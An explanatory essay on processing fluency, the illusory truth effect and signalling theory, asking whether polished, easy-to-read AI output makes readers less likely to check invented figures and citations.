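# Processing fluency and the checking of polished AI output

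## What is processing fluency, and why might it affect checking?

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, read, understand or recall something. Psychologists have studied it for several decades, largely because it affects judgments it has little to do with. For example, people tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to read, and shares as worth more when the company has a pronounceable name. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce clean, confident prose whether or not the content is right. A reader who finds the prose easy may feel, without thinking about it, that checking it is not worth the effort.

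Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system for a short report on staff turnover. It arrives within a minute, with headings, a table and a tidy summary. A sentence on the third page gives the cost of replacing a nurse as 38% of a year's salary. The model made that number up, but it is plausible, the sentence reads as smoothly as the ones around it, and everything around it is correct. The manager can spend ten minutes looking for a source or send the report on without checking the number.

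Large firms have evidently published invented material. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed its account of what they were doing. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covers a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. In November 2026, Accenture was accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026). The people responsible for these reports may have checked nothing, checked and missed the problems, or run out of time, so polish need not have played any part.

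A model can be fluent and wrong because of how it learns. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) identifies this training as one cause of the problem because it favours coherent language over factual accuracy. Every sentence in the training text carries some information about grammar and style, but perhaps only one, or none, gives the true cost of replacing a nurse. The model can therefore give a plausible figure where one is expected without having the correct one. A person usually needed some skill and some knowledge of the subject to write an equally professional page. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that language models break this connection, because text can now sound professional regardless of what its author knows.

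### The feeling of ease and its sources

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean a reader's feeling of ease. Good prose is one common cause. Diemand-Yauman et al. (2011) define the opposite, disfluency, as the subjective experience of difficulty, which they distinguish from the objective difficulty of the task. For example, an argument in pale grey type feels harder to follow than the same argument in black, even though it has no extra steps. Researchers create disfluency deliberately with awkward fonts, but a bad photocopy can also create it by accident.

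Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, compare the feeling of ease to hunger. Hunger roughly indicates blood glucose, which people cannot sense directly, and the feeling of ease roughly indicates mental processes they cannot observe. The feeling is usually faint, and *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) places it at the edge of awareness. The paper also notes that researchers seldom ask people about the feeling directly. Instead, they make something easier to process, observe a change in judgment, and infer that a feeling of ease led to the change. Much of the evidence on fluency therefore doesn't include a direct measure of the feeling.

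Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing. Schwarz et al. (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, attribute it to factors such as the contrast between letters and background, the legibility of a font or handwriting, and the clarity of a recording. Linguistic fluency comes from common words and simple sentences. In the experiment in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024), readers reported that a plain message about technology regulation was easier than a version full of pedantic vocabulary, which used "falsify" instead of "reject". Conceptual fluency is ease of grasping meaning. It rises when a message is coherent, suits its context or deals with something the reader already knows.

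Retrieval fluency is the ease with which things come to mind. Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe a 1991 experiment in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Twelve occasions are better evidence of assertiveness than six, but they are harder to recall, and people who had struggled to find twelve rated themselves as less assertive. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told participants that background music was affecting how easy or hard recall felt. The participants had misinterpreted a real feeling of difficulty. Schwarz et al. consider it typical that people notice such feelings more readily than their source.

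How easy a text is to process depends partly on the reader. Schwarz et al. list native language, background knowledge, tiredness and distraction among the influences, so a report that a nursing specialist reads easily may be hard work for a new finance officer. Expectations also matter, and Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that the absolute level of ease matters less than one might suppose. They compare it to lifting a barbell, which is unremarkable if it weighs what it should but startling if it turns out to be light plastic. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) add the person's own aims, including whether they want to reach certainty or avoid it.

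### One feeling or several?

Psychologists have mostly treated the different sources of fluency as producing one kind of experience. Schwarz et al. use the single term "processing fluency" because, they argue, the sources feel alike and have similar effects. This conveniently allows findings about fonts to be applied to prose, but it is an assumption. Unkelbach and Greifeneder accept it but point out that the usual argument for it is invalid. Even if contrast and repetition both raise belief, it does not follow that they produce the same feeling.

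They put more weight on a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach. Participants judged statements shown in strong or weak colour contrast, and some learned from feedback that the easy-to-read statements tended to be false. Everyone then judged statements in black on white, half of them familiar from an earlier stage. Those participants who had learned that easy-to-read statements were often false now tended to call the familiar ones false. They had applied what they learned about contrast to repetition, as one would expect if both create the same sense of ease.

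Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found a limit to this. They showed 264 people trivia statements in high or low contrast. Half of the statements paraphrased ones the participants had already seen, so their meaning was familiar but their appearance was new. One group rated how true each statement was on a six-point scale, and the other rated how pretty it was. Repetition raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52, while high contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. Contrast changed the prettiness rating by a full point, while repetition had no detectable effect on it. The effect on prettiness rules out the explanation that the contrast manipulation was too weak to do anything.

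In a second experiment, 102 people learned which judgment to make only after the statement had left the screen, so they could not skip the content or ignore the colours. Repetition again affected judgments of truth much more than contrast did. Vogel and colleagues also describe a study by Silva and others that used the same kind of training as Unkelbach's but varied both contrast and repetition in the final test. Participants applied the training only to contrast and continued to trust repeated statements.

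The size of such differences needs a common scale, because a tenth of a point on one questionnaire may mean more than half a point on another. Cohen's *d* supplies one. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Hedges' *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group; at 0.2 the figure is 58%, and at zero it is 50%. Vogel and colleagues use a different measure, but the standard errors in their first experiment imply a spread of about 0.8 points, which gives a *d* of roughly 0.5 for repetition and little more than 0.1 for contrast. A *d* calculated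 from ratings does not show how many people would act differently.

Vogel and colleagues grant that people use contrast to judge truth when it is the only kind of ease available. Wänke and Undorf (2024) make a more basic complaint in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, that different scholars seem to mean different things by fluency and may not realise it. For AI text, this probably means that the sources of ease are not interchangeable. The hospital manager encounters a clean layout, plain sentences and familiar ideas all at once, so the layout may add little to her belief in the 38%.

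### Polish is more than fluency

Besides being easy to read, her report has some length, a sure tone, an orderly structure, reasons for its recommendations and perhaps references. Polish covers all of these surface qualities, and fluency is only one of them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier findings that users tend to trust answers with references even when the sources are irrelevant or do not exist, and that a confident tone leads them to overestimate how reliable an answer is. *Plausibility as Failure* likewise reports that phrases such as "I am sure" significantly increase trust.

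Features of a polished answer can win a reader's trust without making the answer feel easy to read. A reference implies that someone could look the claim up. A reader who gives weight to "I am sure" is treating it as testimony, as she would if a colleague had said it. Length may suggest that work went into the answer. A long answer with a full explanation is less fluent than a bare one, because it takes more effort to read, but it may still win more trust. The explanation might also help her check the answer by giving her steps she can test.

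If people prefer a polished answer to a rough one, that preference alone doesn't show that fluency is the cause. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to vary how easily the text reads while keeping the facts, length, tone and references the same, and preferably ask readers how easy they found it.

### From ease to checking

Many psychologists distinguish intuitive thinking, which is fast and largely automatic, from analytic thinking, which is slow, takes effort and can correct a first impression. An intuitive response to the 38% is that it sounds about right. Analytic thinking might raise the question of whether the salary in that sentence includes overtime, or whether the figure squares with the hospital's own budget. With that distinction in hand, the worry about polished AI output comes apart into three claims:

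- Ease raises belief. The manager finds the 38% more credible because the sentence reads smoothly. The truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, is the best-known finding of this sort.
- Ease reduces analytic thinking. The smooth sentence gives her no sense that anything needs working out, so she settles for her first impression.
- Polish reduces checking. She would have looked for a source if the same content had reached her as rough notes, and she does not look because it arrived as a finished report.

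Each of these claims could be true without the next. For example, a reader whose belief has risen by half a point on a six-point scale may reason just as carefully as before. Unkelbach and Greifeneder meant their model to cover most effects of fluency on judgment, but they leave out its influence on thinking styles because they are unsure how that influence fits with the model.

The link between thinking and checking is also uncertain. Thinking hard might not expose the 38% error, because the number is plausible and fits the rest of the report. The manager would need an outside source. A hospital that required someone to trace every figure would catch the error without anyone thinking hard about it. The decision to check also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort the search would take, a trade-off that the theory of the expected value of control applies to mental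 effort in general. If polish does reduce checking, the cause might be the references or the confident tone rather than ease of processing.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* states that users rarely verify AI output systematically. This does not show that polish reduces checking, because users may neglect rough answers just as much as smooth ones. Only a study that compares the two can show whether polish matters, and it has to record what people do, such as opening a source or correcting an error, as well as how much trust they report.

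Ease may even help readers tell true information from false. The 1,019 participants in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* first did an easy or a difficult task: they read a plain or a pedantic message, or they listed two or eight leaders of technology companies. Then they sorted true information from false. Those who found the task easier felt more able to understand current events, and people who felt more able were better at the sorting. The researchers conclude that ease can encourage more discerning reading. But the ease came from the earlier task, not from the false items, so the result has more to do with readers' confidence than with how they respond to a falsehood that is easy to read.

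## Does text that is easy to process seem truer?

There is strong evidence that people tend to find a statement truer when they have seen or heard it before. The evidence is much weaker for the other kinds of ease that psychologists have tested, such as clear type, concrete wording, rhyme and reasons that come readily to mind. This makes the research harder to apply to polished AI output, because repetition is probably the kind of ease least related to polish.

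### Repetition

The standard experiment has two phases. In the exposure phase, participants go through a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. In the test phase, which may follow at once or weeks later, they rate the truth of a second list that mixes statements from the first with new ones. The truth effect is the difference between the two sets of ratings:

truth effect = average rating of repeated statements − average rating of new statements

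*That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the earliest experiments on repetition and perceived truth, which Hasher and colleagues ran in 1977. Their statements included "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false but hard to rule out on the spot. Participants rated the validity of a set of statements, then rated a mixture of old and new ones two weeks later and again two weeks after that. They rated the old statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

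Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the average illusory truth effect at *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings varied as much as they did in Vogel and colleagues' first experiment, this is about 0.3 points on a six-point scale.

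The uncorrected average, which appears in their *Supplementary Information*, was 0.57. Small studies had reported larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing tended to stay unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this with a method called PEESE, which fits a line through the results:

observed effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, so *b*₀, which is 0.37 here, is the effect that the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. The method is less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do. The researchers also had to fill in missing statistics for most of the effect sizes, although other plausible values gave estimates between 0.35 and 0.44. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would bring it down to zero.

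The average hides a lot of variation. From the variances that Ye and colleagues report, the effect differs across conditions with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is more than the average itself. Their breakdown by condition shows where some of this comes from:

| Condition | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: only read or listen | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
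| First task: an unrelated judgment | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| First task: judge the truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| No sign of whether the statement is true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A sign that it is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
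| A sign that it is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Same people judge old and new | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 361 |
| Separate groups judge old and new | 0.17 | −0.28 to 0.61 | 5 |

The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. If they judge its truth then, repeating it later makes it seem little or no truer. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on ease afterwards. They also cite work in which this protection wore off after about two days. Someone skimming an AI report for the first time is more like the participants who only read or listened to the statements, who showed one of the larger effects.

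General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when participants learned after the exposure phase that a particular statement was false, they later rated it as much less true than new statements (*g* = −0.90), although this figure is based on only seven effect sizes. The small notice saying that a chatbot can make mistakes is closer to a general warning.

Repetition made both true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33) seem truer, and the two effects did not reliably differ. A reader who sees every claim twice may therefore believe all of them slightly more without getting worse at telling true claims from false ones. She may also feel surer of her judgments, since Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that repetition raised people's confidence in their truth judgments whether or not the statements were true.

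### Mixed lists and separate groups

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to AI text. Two of the journal's reviewers, whose joint comments appear in the *Peer Review File*, objected that an early draft pooled studies in which each person judges a mixture of repeated and new statements with studies in which one group judges only repeated statements and another only new ones. They pointed to earlier research in which the effect was larger with a mixture. Ye and colleagues then added the comparison, but they had only five effect sizes from separate groups. The resulting interval, −0.28 to 0.61, is too wide to show whether the effect remains when the groups are separate.

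Wänke and Hansen's barbell illustrates this situation. In a mixed list, a repeated statement reads a little more easily than its neighbours, and the reader may notice the change. There is no such change when every statement is equally easy to read. The hospital manager's AI report is equally easy to read throughout, so the sentence with the invented 38% does not stand out from the correct sentences around it. The whole report might still feel easy compared with the rough notes she usually gets from colleagues, but an experiment to test that would have to compare whole documents.

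### Familiarity, memory and prior knowledge

Repetition makes a statement easier to read, but a person who has seen it before may also recognise it, remember where it came from, or find the idea familiar. Any of these could raise belief by itself. People have good reason to trust a claim they seem to have heard from several places, and they may forget that they saw it both times in the same experiment.

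Ye and colleagues describe an alternative to the fluency explanation called referential theory. On this view, a statement seems true when the ideas in it are already linked in memory in a consistent way. Reading that replacing a nurse costs 38% of her salary creates or strengthens links between nurses, turnover and that number. On a second reading, the claim seems right because it fits those links, and the smoother reading might be a by-product. The two theories are hard to separate because both correctly predict that a paraphrase will make a claim seem true about as well as an exact repeat does. Unkelbach's training experiment, in which people learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, suggests that ease is at least part of the cause.

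*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses a diffusion model to try to separate the ways repetition affects judgements of truth. The model treats a true-or-false decision as a running tally that drifts, with some random noise, until it reaches one of two limits. Repetition could start the tally closer to "true" or make it move towards "true" faster. The researchers found that people read repeated items more quickly and leaned towards "true" from the start. The tally also moved faster, but only when the analysis included reading time. So repetition seems to change at least three things, and only one of them, reading speed, is plainly about ease of reading.

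Knowledge seems to protect people from the illusory truth effect less than one would hope. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted among people who knew the relevant facts, and others in which it persisted when researchers paid people to be accurate. Fazio and colleagues explained the finding about knowledge with a model in which fluency dominates, so people can rely on how easily they process a statement without consulting what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revisits that model.

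Repetition does not, however, reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. If the AI report had put the cost of replacing a nurse at forty times her salary, reading the figure twice would probably not have made it more believable. This limit does not protect readers from a figure that a language model invents because it is plausible.

Ye and colleagues could not test how these conditions combine, for example whether an early truth judgment protects experts more than novices, because too few studies covered each combination. Data on individual responses would help, and *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes an open collection of such data from 59 studies and 12,249 participants.

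### Visual contrast

Researchers can avoid the problem of memory by showing each statement once and changing only how it looks. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, gave 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students called a statement true more often when its colour was easy to see.

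The difference was small, with a *d* of about 0.13. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, participants called the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easy ones somewhat more often, whether or not they were correct. On that account, the clearer type made participants slightly more likely to answer "true", and the paler type did not make them suspicious.

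Later work suggested that a sudden change might matter more than contrast itself. In 2008 Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported that a clear statement seemed truer when it followed several faint ones, which fits the idea that people respond to unexpected ease. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested this in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many faint or clear statements came in a row, and in one condition added a step to calibrate the colours.

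Aktepe and Heck's participants read the clear statements faster than the faint ones, so the colours affected how easy the reading was. But neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected the truth ratings. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Some participants may have read faster without feeling that the reading was easier. The result is still relevant to real documents, which produce similarly subtle differences.

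The differences in contrast that researchers have tried have had small effects on belief or none. The reviewers in the *Peer Review File* warn against concluding from this that ease of grasping meaning matters and ease of seeing does not. A fair comparison would need a contrast and an amount of repetition that make people feel equal amounts of ease. The colours in Vogel and colleagues' experiment changed how pretty the statements looked, but that does not show that they made reading easier by as much as repetition did.

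### Concrete wording

Wording matters more than colour for AI text, since a language model can put the same fact in many ways. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people found concretely worded trivia truer than abstractly worded trivia. For example, "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", although both are false. They suggested that a verb such as "wrote" brings a specific action to mind. The effect was medium-sized, but only 46 people took part.

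*The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data. It used translations of the original 52 statements, which the first author of the original study checked. The analysis included 246 students who filled in paper questionnaires and 220 people who took part online.

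Each participant rated both kinds of statement, so the researchers used a version of *d* for paired ratings:

*d*z = average difference between a person's two ratings / standard deviation of those differences

The effect size (*d*z) was 0.48 in the original study, but in the replications it was 0.08 on paper and 0.11 online. On paper, concrete statements averaged 3.57 on a six-point scale and abstract ones 3.54. Online, the averages were 3.66 and 3.63. The replication data are compatible with a tiny effect but rule out one half the size of the original.

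Henderson and colleagues convincingly failed to show that concrete wording makes statements seem truer. Their result is weaker evidence about plain prose in general, because they kept the concrete and abstract versions about equally long and used equally common words in both, so neither was hard to read. A model's tidy paragraph and a colleague's tangled one typically differ much more in how easy they are to read.

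### Rhyme

Rhyme is the best-known example of style making a statement seem truer. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings and replaced one of the rhyming words in each with a synonym, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students then rated how well each saying described human behaviour on a nine-point scale. No student saw two versions of the same saying.

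The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, compared with 5.15 and 5.33 for the two kinds of altered version. Differences of more than a point are large for this field. When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, all 60 students said no.

Ease may not explain the result. The students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and rhyme made no difference. The averages were 7.06 for the originals and 6.83 and 7.11 for the altered versions. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed instead that people treat a pleasing form as a sign of truth. These explanations may overlap. Schwarz (2023) argues that fluency underlies judgments of both beauty and truth, so people are likely to find the same thing beautiful and true. A rhyming saying might also read more smoothly without being easier to understand.

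Some of the altered sayings also sound odd for reasons unrelated to rhyme, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners", which replaced "Great spenders are bad lenders". Sayings about human nature are also vague enough to be true in some sense, so people may have partly taken "accurate" to mean "well put". They are less likely to do this with a statistic about nursing costs.

Direct replications of the rhyme experiment are scarce. The closest later evidence concerns sentences whose second half reverses the first, such as "all for one, one for all". People judged these sentences more accurate than paraphrases that broke the pattern, and PsyPost reports that faster processing explained the difference. This is evidence that style affects belief, and it makes ease of processing a more likely cause than it seemed in 1999. But language models usually answer questions in ordinary prose, and neither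 study shows that writing such prose well has the same effect.

### Ease of finding reasons

Text can also seem right because the reader quickly thinks of reasons it would be. The classic evidence for this kind of ease is the 1991 experiment on recalling assertive behaviour, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results.

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies that asked people for either a few or many examples. They found a medium-sized ease-of-retrieval effect on average, which shrank by up to a third when they allowed for unpublished results. They estimated from people's own reports of difficulty that between a third and a half of the effect came from the feeling of ease. The rest must have another cause. For instance, people asked for many examples may also think of more counterexamples.

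Large replications have failed to find the ease-of-retrieval effect. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, 2021) repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and found no effect. It also reports three studies in which witnesses gave reasons for identifying a suspect or recalled times when their memory had been strong or weak. In three of the four studies, people found the longer task harder, but this did not change how confident or assertive they said they were. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) cites another failed replication in a large, nationally representative US sample and contrasts it with the many small studies in the meta-analysis.

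The large studies probably deserve more weight. To correct for missing results, researchers have to guess at what nobody published, whereas those running a big study with a fixed plan report whatever they find. The corrected estimate for repetition also rests on many small studies, so it could have the same problem. But Ye and colleagues rated 43 of their 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the effects in those studies did not reliably differ from those in the others.

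*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) reports two experiments that test more directly whether people believe what they read. In the first, 128 people read six news headlines, three real and three fake, chosen because earlier readers had found it hard to tell which were real. Some participants wrote two reasons why each headline might be true, and some wrote six. Others wrote two or six reasons why it might be false. All participants then rated each headline's credibility on a nine-point scale.

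Writing six reasons felt harder than writing two, but it made no reliable difference to how credible people found the headlines. Credibility did depend on whether people had argued for the headlines (an average rating of 4.92) or against them (3.65). Familiar headlines also seemed more credible. In the second experiment, 135 people wrote only supporting reasons, and half of them had just 20 seconds for each. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more on how easy the writing felt, but the number of reasons still had no effect.

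In these experiments, even giving two reasons felt hard, with a typical difficulty rating of nearly 7 out of 9, so no task was truly easy. The samples were also too small to rule out a small effect, and participants who had just argued for a headline may have felt obliged to rate it highly. Still, the result suggests a different worry about AI answers. A model usually gives reasons for its claims, and those reasons could persuade a reader because of what they say, however easily they come to mind.

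### From trivia to long AI answers

Repetition is the only one of these kinds of ease with a dependable effect on belief. It could affect readers of a single AI answer, since long answers often make the same point in a summary, a table and a recommendation. Paraphrases seem to work at least as well as exact repeats. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repeats, although only 16 effect sizes involved paraphrases and the difference was not reliable. The hospital manager might well find the 38% a little more convincing on page three if she had already read it in the opening summary, but the same would be true if the report were badly written.

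The size of the effect in real use is harder to guess. News headlines are more realistic than trivia, and repetition made them seem true to a lesser degree. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by a *d* of 1.12, about three times the average effect of repetition. The two figures come from different kinds of experiment, but people evidently also rely a lot on a headline's content when judging it.

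Fake headlines, though, are often sensational, and readers can have a view about them before they look anything up. An invented statistic like the 38% is dull, specific and plausible. That makes it more like a trivia statement, which researchers choose because participants are unlikely to know the answer. So the results for trivia may be a fair guide to how readers treat small factual errors in AI text, but a poor guide to how they treat a bold conclusion that they have opinions about.

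A long answer also gives the reader more ways to spot an error than a single sentence does. She can notice that the 38% does not fit a total on the next page, or that the recommendation does not follow from the table. But she has much more to read and, unlike the participants in the experiments, is not asked after each sentence whether it is true.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that a real reader can look things up, which would have spoiled the data in most of these experiments. When Henderson and colleagues ran their wording study online, they excluded nine people who admitted using technology to find the answers. This was sensible for a study of belief, but we would want the hospital manager to look things up as those people did.

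## Is ease of reading still a reasonable guide to accuracy?

People may have good reason to treat ease as a sign of truth. Most of what they hear from family, colleagues and reference books is true. True claims also tend to be repeated, whereas mistakes vary from one person to the next. A claim that feels familiar is therefore more likely than average to be right. Reber and Unkelbach made this case in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010), using probability theory to show that ease is a reliable sign of truth as long as most of the statements a person has encountered are true.

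There is a different reason to trust good prose, which is that an author who understands a subject can usually explain it more clearly than one who doesn't. Someone who has corrected the punctuation has probably looked at the numbers too. The link is loose, since many careful researchers write badly. It also depends on who is writing, just as the argument about repetition depends on how much of what people hear is true.

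*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* defends trust in repetition with a formal model of a source that usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. People who believe such a source more when it repeats a statement end up with more accurate beliefs. For example, a colleague might recall figures correctly four times in five and otherwise give one of twenty wrong figures at random. If she gives the same figure on two separate days, it is right more than 99% of the time, because two random errors would rarely produce the same number.

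The model predicts an exception when a source mostly conveys falsehoods. The researchers tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 people. Repetition raised belief much less when most of the statements were false than when most were true. It did not raise belief for a majority of the people who saw mostly false statements, and it seems to have lowered belief for some.

Repetition within a single AI report is poor evidence of accuracy, even if the model is usually right. The hospital manager reads the 38% in the opening summary and again on page three. The model generates each word from the text so far, which already contained the 38% by page three, so the second mention is more a copy of the first than independent confirmation. Asking the same question in a new conversation would tell her a little more, although the model could easily make the same mistake again.

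### How much polish should change the odds

Cue validity is how well a cue, such as smooth prose, tracks what people use it to judge, such as accuracy. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on what a cue is worth. Suppose half of all reports on a subject are reliable, and that 80% of the reliable ones and 30% of the unreliable ones are polished. The probability that a polished report is reliable is then:

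P(reliable | polished) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73

In a pile of 200 such reports, 80 of the 100 reliable ones and 30 of the 100 unreliable ones are polished. Of the 110 polished reports, 80 (73%) are reliable, so a reader is right to treat polish as some evidence of reliability.

Now suppose that everyone starts writing with a language model, and 80% of the unreliable reports become polished as well:

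P(reliable | polished) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.50

Polish now leaves the reader exactly where she started. The general rule is easier to see with odds:

odds after seeing polish = odds before × P(polished | reliable) / P(polished | unreliable)

In this example, the last fraction falls to 1 from about 2.7. If unreliable reports were polished more often than reliable ones, it would fall below 1, and polish would be a reason for suspicion.

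Roughness also stops being useful as a warning sign, and this may be the bigger loss. Before language models, in this example, 20 of the reliable reports and 70 of the unreliable ones were rough. A rough report had only a 22% chance of being reliable, and a reader who checked just the rough ones would have caught 70 of the 100 unreliable reports. Afterwards, a rough report is as likely to be reliable as any other. The percentages are made up, and the real ones surely differ between subjects and kinds of document.

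### Can people learn to distrust ease?

A sensible reader would stop relying on ease if it stopped being a good sign, and people can learn to do this in the laboratory. In Unkelbach's 2007 experiment, feedback that easy-to-read statements were usually false led people to distrust familiar ones as well. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, describe two related findings. When Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) told people that every statement they had seen earlier was false, people changed how they interpreted ease accordingly. Jalbert and colleagues (2020) reported that warning people that a fairly large share of the statements had been false substantially reduced the truth effect. The general warnings that Ye and colleagues reviewed had no detectable effect, so a warning may have to give people a definite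 reason to expect falsehoods.

Learning may also be limited to one source of fluency. Vogel and colleagues describe a study by Silva in which people who had learned to distrust clear contrast still trusted repetition. By analogy, a manager who learns to distrust a slick layout might still trust ideas that sound familiar.

Bell and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation, in which people have reason to be suspicious but nobody tells them that a particular claim is false. Their 527 participants read 60 claims about products with invented brand names such as Yabu and Ibutu. Labels marked some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies, and the rest had no source. One group saw 60% advertising claims and 20% scientific claims, while the other saw 20% advertising and 60% scientific. After doing some arithmetic problems, all participants rated the truth of the same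 60 claims mixed with 60 new ones.

Repetition made claims seem truer in both groups, and the amount of advertising made no difference, even though people who have just read mostly advertising have less reason to treat familiarity as a sign of truth. Participants had probably noticed how much of what they read was advertising, because in the team's earlier work the same proportions influenced people's guesses about where a statement had come from. This suggests that people can notice the mix without using it to judge truth. In a second experiment, participants judged the truth of each claim when they first read it, and repetition then no longer made claims seem truer, whether or not most of them were advertising.

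These results are compatible with *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, because an advertisement is suspect but not necessarily false. A chatbot user is probably more like the people reading advertisements. She knows the system makes mistakes, but most of its answers are right and the wrong ones aren't labeled. Both studies varied repetition, though, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would adjust to smooth prose.

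### When polish was expensive

Economists have a theory of why a polished document might be good evidence of ability. In a model that Michael Spence published in 1973, a signal is informative if it costs less to people who have the quality it is supposed to show. Applied to polish, capable authors will take the trouble and less capable ones won't, provided that:

cost to a capable author < benefit of seeming capable < cost to a less capable author

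Language models bring both costs close to zero. Everyone can then afford polish, and it no longer separates the two kinds of author.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application combines a price with a short written proposal. A language model scored a large share of the proposals on nine criteria. Five covered how well the proposal was tailored to the job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description, and these counted double. The other four were more generic, such as clear English and a professional tone.

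Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job by the same amount as lowering the bid by $26. The average bid was about $149. In applications from after March 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to lowering the bid by only $11 to $15, depending on which applications the researchers counted.

The likely reason is that the score no longer reflected effort. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote higher-scoring proposals, and effort predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. The scores also stopped predicting how well the job went.

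Even before ChatGPT, employers paid extra only for proposals tailored to the job. The amount they would pay for the generic qualities of good writing was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense, because a worker could paste one flawless proposal into a hundred applications. Only a tailored proposal showed that the worker had spent time on that particular job.

AI also makes it easy to tailor a report to its reader. The manager's report probably names her hospital and refers to its wards and shift patterns. A few years ago, such details would have been decent evidence that a person had thought about her hospital, and they may have reassured her more than the smooth sentences did.

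Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carried no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, than in the market before ChatGPT. These results come from a model, so they don't show how actual hiring changed.

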